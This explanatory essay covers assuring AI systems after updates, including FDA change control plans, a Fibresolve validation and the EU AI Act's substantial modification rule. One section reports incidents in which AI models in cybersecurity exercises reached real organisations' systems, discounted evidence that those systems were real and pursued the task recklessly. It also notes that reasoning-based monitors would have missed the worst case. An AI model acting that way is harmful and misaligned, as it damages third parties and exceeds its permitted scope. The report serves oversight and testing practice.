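Nobody altered the agent on 6 or 19 April, so a log that records only software changes would miss both departures, although the second could expose people's payslips. Someone has to check for changes in the agent's surroundings, for example by counting submissions each week.

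The company also has a reason to classify awkward changes as "log only", because reassessment takes time and may end the trial. ONR inspects how vendors apply their change procedures. The insurer could do the same on a smaller scale by choosing a few "log only" entries each month and asking the company why no claim depends on them.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that expects to improve its product every year may prefer to have the improvements assessed together with the original. In December 2022, Congress provided for this in American medical device law by adding a section on *predetermined change control plans*. The maker includes the plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without applying again.

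The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts. The hospital's vendor could fill them in as follows:

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the breast X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | Once a year, the vendor retrains the model with images from newly released X-ray machines |
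| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce each change | New images for training, separate images for testing, the original pass marks, and a way to return to the old version |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks | Retraining may worsen results on older machines, so the vendor tests those as well |

Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the maker has to consider the changes individually and cumulatively. The maker also has to carry them out exactly as the plan prescribes, and any deviation still requires a new application. FDA Law Blog's *Small change FDAs final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML* (2025) adds that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can take another approach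 that satisfies the law.

These plans suit changes the vendor can foresee, such as more training data, another type of scanner or one more input. A vendor that doesn't yet know how its next model will work can't describe it. If it wrote only "improvements to the model", the regulator would be approving a product that nobody has described.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan. Fifteen of these were for radiology. The researchers suggest that makers were unsure how to put the idea into practice.

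The timing probably explains part of this. FDA issued the first final version of its guidance on 4 December 2024, and the typical device had spent 162 days in review, so nearly all of these makers must have applied when they had only a draft to follow. The count is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure how makers responded to the final guidance.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is software that examines a CT scan and indicates whether the patient probably has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy to do so, which can cause serious complications or death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, along with a plan for later changes to the software.

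*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second version, which the maker, IMVARIA, built under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. The permitted change added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the two models and falls back on version 1 when any of this information is missing.

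The plan required version 2 to reach the same pass marks as the original for sensitivity (cases flagged) and specificity (other patients cleared). It also set a margin of 10 percentage points for comparing the two versions. The team ran both on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30%, and no more than 10 points worse than version 1 | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
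| Specificity | Above 80%, and no more than 10 points worse than version 1 | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

Version 2 passed. Allowing for chance, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 points worse than version 1's to 9.1 points better, and its specificity anywhere from 0.5 points worse to 3.7 points better. Both ranges are well within the 10-point margin.

The comparison is good evidence that the update did no great harm on these patients, but only weak evidence that it helped. The two versions gave different answers for only 10 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and report that it wasn't statistically significant.

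Passing also doesn't mean that Fibresolve is good at finding the disease. Version 2 missed 46 of the 83 patients who had it. To pass, the software needed a sensitivity significantly above 30%. With 83 patients, that means finding about 33, so it could have missed about 50 and still passed. Among people whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. The extra information about each patient didn't improve detection in this group, whose disease is the hardest to see on a scan.

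A low pass mark for sensitivity can make sense if doctors use only the positive results, perhaps to spare some patients a biopsy. But 26 of the 63 people whom version 2 flagged (41%) didn't have the disease, so a doctor who treated every positive result as a diagnosis would have misdiagnosed them. Whether the software is good enough depends on what doctors do after a positive result, and the pass marks don't cover that.

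IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same 300 patients, from two American centres, that it had used to test version 1. This makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets an easier group. IMVARIA reports that none of these patients were in the data used to train version 2. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and could have chosen an improvement that suited this group. If it tests versions 3 and 4 on them as well, it may gradually tailor the software to these 300 people. Company staff co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges that the study isn't an independent validation.

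A system can perform very differently on new patients. Version 1's sensitivity was 67% on the data that IMVARIA used to validate it during development, but 41% on all 300 patients in the study and 55% on the 137 with the type of detailed scan for which Fibresolve is intended. The study's scans date from 2005 to 2018, so even if version 2 matched its description perfectly, that wouldn't show how well it works with today's scanners and patients.

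The plan compares version 2 with the version that the FDA authorised, which guards against a common problem: performance declining gradually over several updates. If each version only had to come within 10 percentage points of the previous one, three updates could reduce sensitivity from 41% to 11% without failing any comparison. The plan's fixed minimum of 30% would also prevent this. A product without such a minimum should always be compared with its original baseline.

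### When an updated system counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that the systems comply before putting them on the market, and again after a *substantial modification*, which in the Act's terms results in a new AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose (definition quoted in Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*).

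Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment are exempt. This resembles the American plans, but Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, so it is unclear whether "periodic retraining" would be enough. Until there are official standards, they would treat retraining as substantial if it alters medically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This seems a sensible default, though a court or regulator may read the Act differently.

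Khan and Saeed work through a case in which a system's behaviour changes even though its provider has changed nothing. A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency runs on another company's general-purpose model. That company retrains its model, and the chatbot starts ranking patients differently. Khan and Saeed recommend that the chatbot's provider compare the new behaviour with its earlier test results and reassess the system, returning to the last validated version in the meantime. This works only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the provider's contract with the supplier should cover both access to old versions and notice of changes.

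In a more difficult example from Ferrario, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds rules to make it fairer to older patients, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also modify it. Its accuracy stays the same, but its explanations become useless to doctors. The provider insists it is the same system, while many doctors think it needs a full reassessment.

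Ferrario argues that under the Act a substantial modification is enough to make a system new, but that the Act has no complete test for when a changed system remains the same, or for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In the example, the provider has sold the system to twelve institutions. If it fails at one, the authorities need to know whether the other eleven have the same system or a version that has diverged from it.

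Ferrario proposes treating two versions of a system as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same overall level of trustworthiness. The level would combine measures such as accuracy and safety into a few broad bands, so that a small dip in one measure wouldn't trigger a reassessment. The first two conditions are helpful, and they resemble the intended purpose and claims in a target description. The third has the usual weakness of combined scores, because a gain in one measure can hide a loss in another. Providers would also choose how to weigh the measures, though Ferrario wants them to declare and justify their choices.

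An assessor can often avoid deciding whether a changed system is still the same system by asking which claims about it still have support. In the emergency department, new tests could support the claim about accuracy even though the claim that doctors can use the explanations has failed. The doctors and the provider could agree on both points without agreeing on whether the system is "the same". Regulators can't always avoid the question, because the Act requires a new assessment for a new system.

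### Checking the system and its surroundings

Once the builders have finished, the parties go through the baseline entry by entry. The payroll company checks that the model version is the one it chose, and submits a 500-line change to see whether the gate blocks the merge. The hospital runs the tests it planned and compares the results with its pass marks. These checks are mostly verification, and they can succeed even when the system's surroundings are quite different from the description.

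In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, which required the models to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

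An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Neither knew the connection was open. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, but Anthropic found the first three only in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

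The instructions to the models said there was no internet access, but apparently nobody had verified this assumption about the environment. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the partner's test environments had been isolated as intended.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. A safer model might have stopped, and closing the connection would have kept even a reckless model away from real systems. Anyone relying on both protections has to check each separately.

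The checks should also be independent of the system. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Testing whether a computer can reach the internet is better than relying on what the model writes about the connection.

Much of this checking has to wait until the system is in place. ONR accepts that a vendor can't supply some evidence until manufacturers have made and tested the equipment. It requires the vendor to collect the assumptions and commitments in its safety case as it goes along, in a form that it can hand over to the plant's future operator. The payroll company needs a similar list for its agent, with a practical check for each assumption:

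- To check that the outside firm reports test results correctly, the company repeats some of the tests on its own computers.
- To check that the duty engineer can review 20 changes a day properly, it plants a few known errors among them and counts how many the engineer finds.
- To check that the agent has no access to customer data, someone tries to open a customer's file from the agent's account.

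The company should repeat these checks during the trial, because an engineer who reviews changes carefully in the first week may be approving them without reading them by the tenth week.

### When the system and its description differ

The hospital's release card included results only from the newer of its two X-ray machines, although the baseline covers both. Suppose the hospital now tests the software on images from the older machine. The software reduces the share of cancers that radiologists miss by 3 percentage points, but it needed a reduction of 5 to pass. The hospital can ask the vendor for a fix, use the software only with the newer machine, or revise the description and reassess.

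Fixing the software leaves the original promise unchanged. The vendor might retrain the model with more images from older machines, but this could make it worse on the newer machine, so the hospital has to test the model on both again. The tests require new images, and collecting enough could take months.

Limiting the software to the newer machine is quicker, and the existing tests support that use. The limit needs to be enforced, for example by having the software reject any image from the older machine. The hospital should also find out who would lose out. If the older machine is in a van that visits villages, the women screened there would get no help from the software, and the hospital may decide that this is unacceptable.

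Revising the description is right when it was wrong. The payroll company expected at most 100 code submissions a day and got 130. Fixing the agent won't change how much code the company's engineers write, so the company has to put the real number in the description and work out again whether one duty engineer is enough.

The hospital's case is more doubtful. It may sincerely think a 3-point improvement is worthwhile, but it would be lowering a pass mark after seeing the result. It has already paid for the software and trained its radiologists, so everyone involved has a reason to find 3 points acceptable. The hospital should keep the old baseline, publish the change with its reasons, and ask for a new verdict. It could also describe the software to a few radiologists who haven't seen the results and ask what improvement they would require on the older machine. If they answer 5 points, the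 hospital should fix the software or limit its use.

These decisions take time, so the parties should agree beforehand on what happens in the meantime. Khan and Saeed say the responsible organisation should suspend, restrict or correct a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. As a temporary measure, the payroll company can easily let its agent keep commenting on changes while the duty engineer does all the merging. But one engineer can't review 130 changes a day, so the company needs to know who else will help before it switches off the agent's merging.
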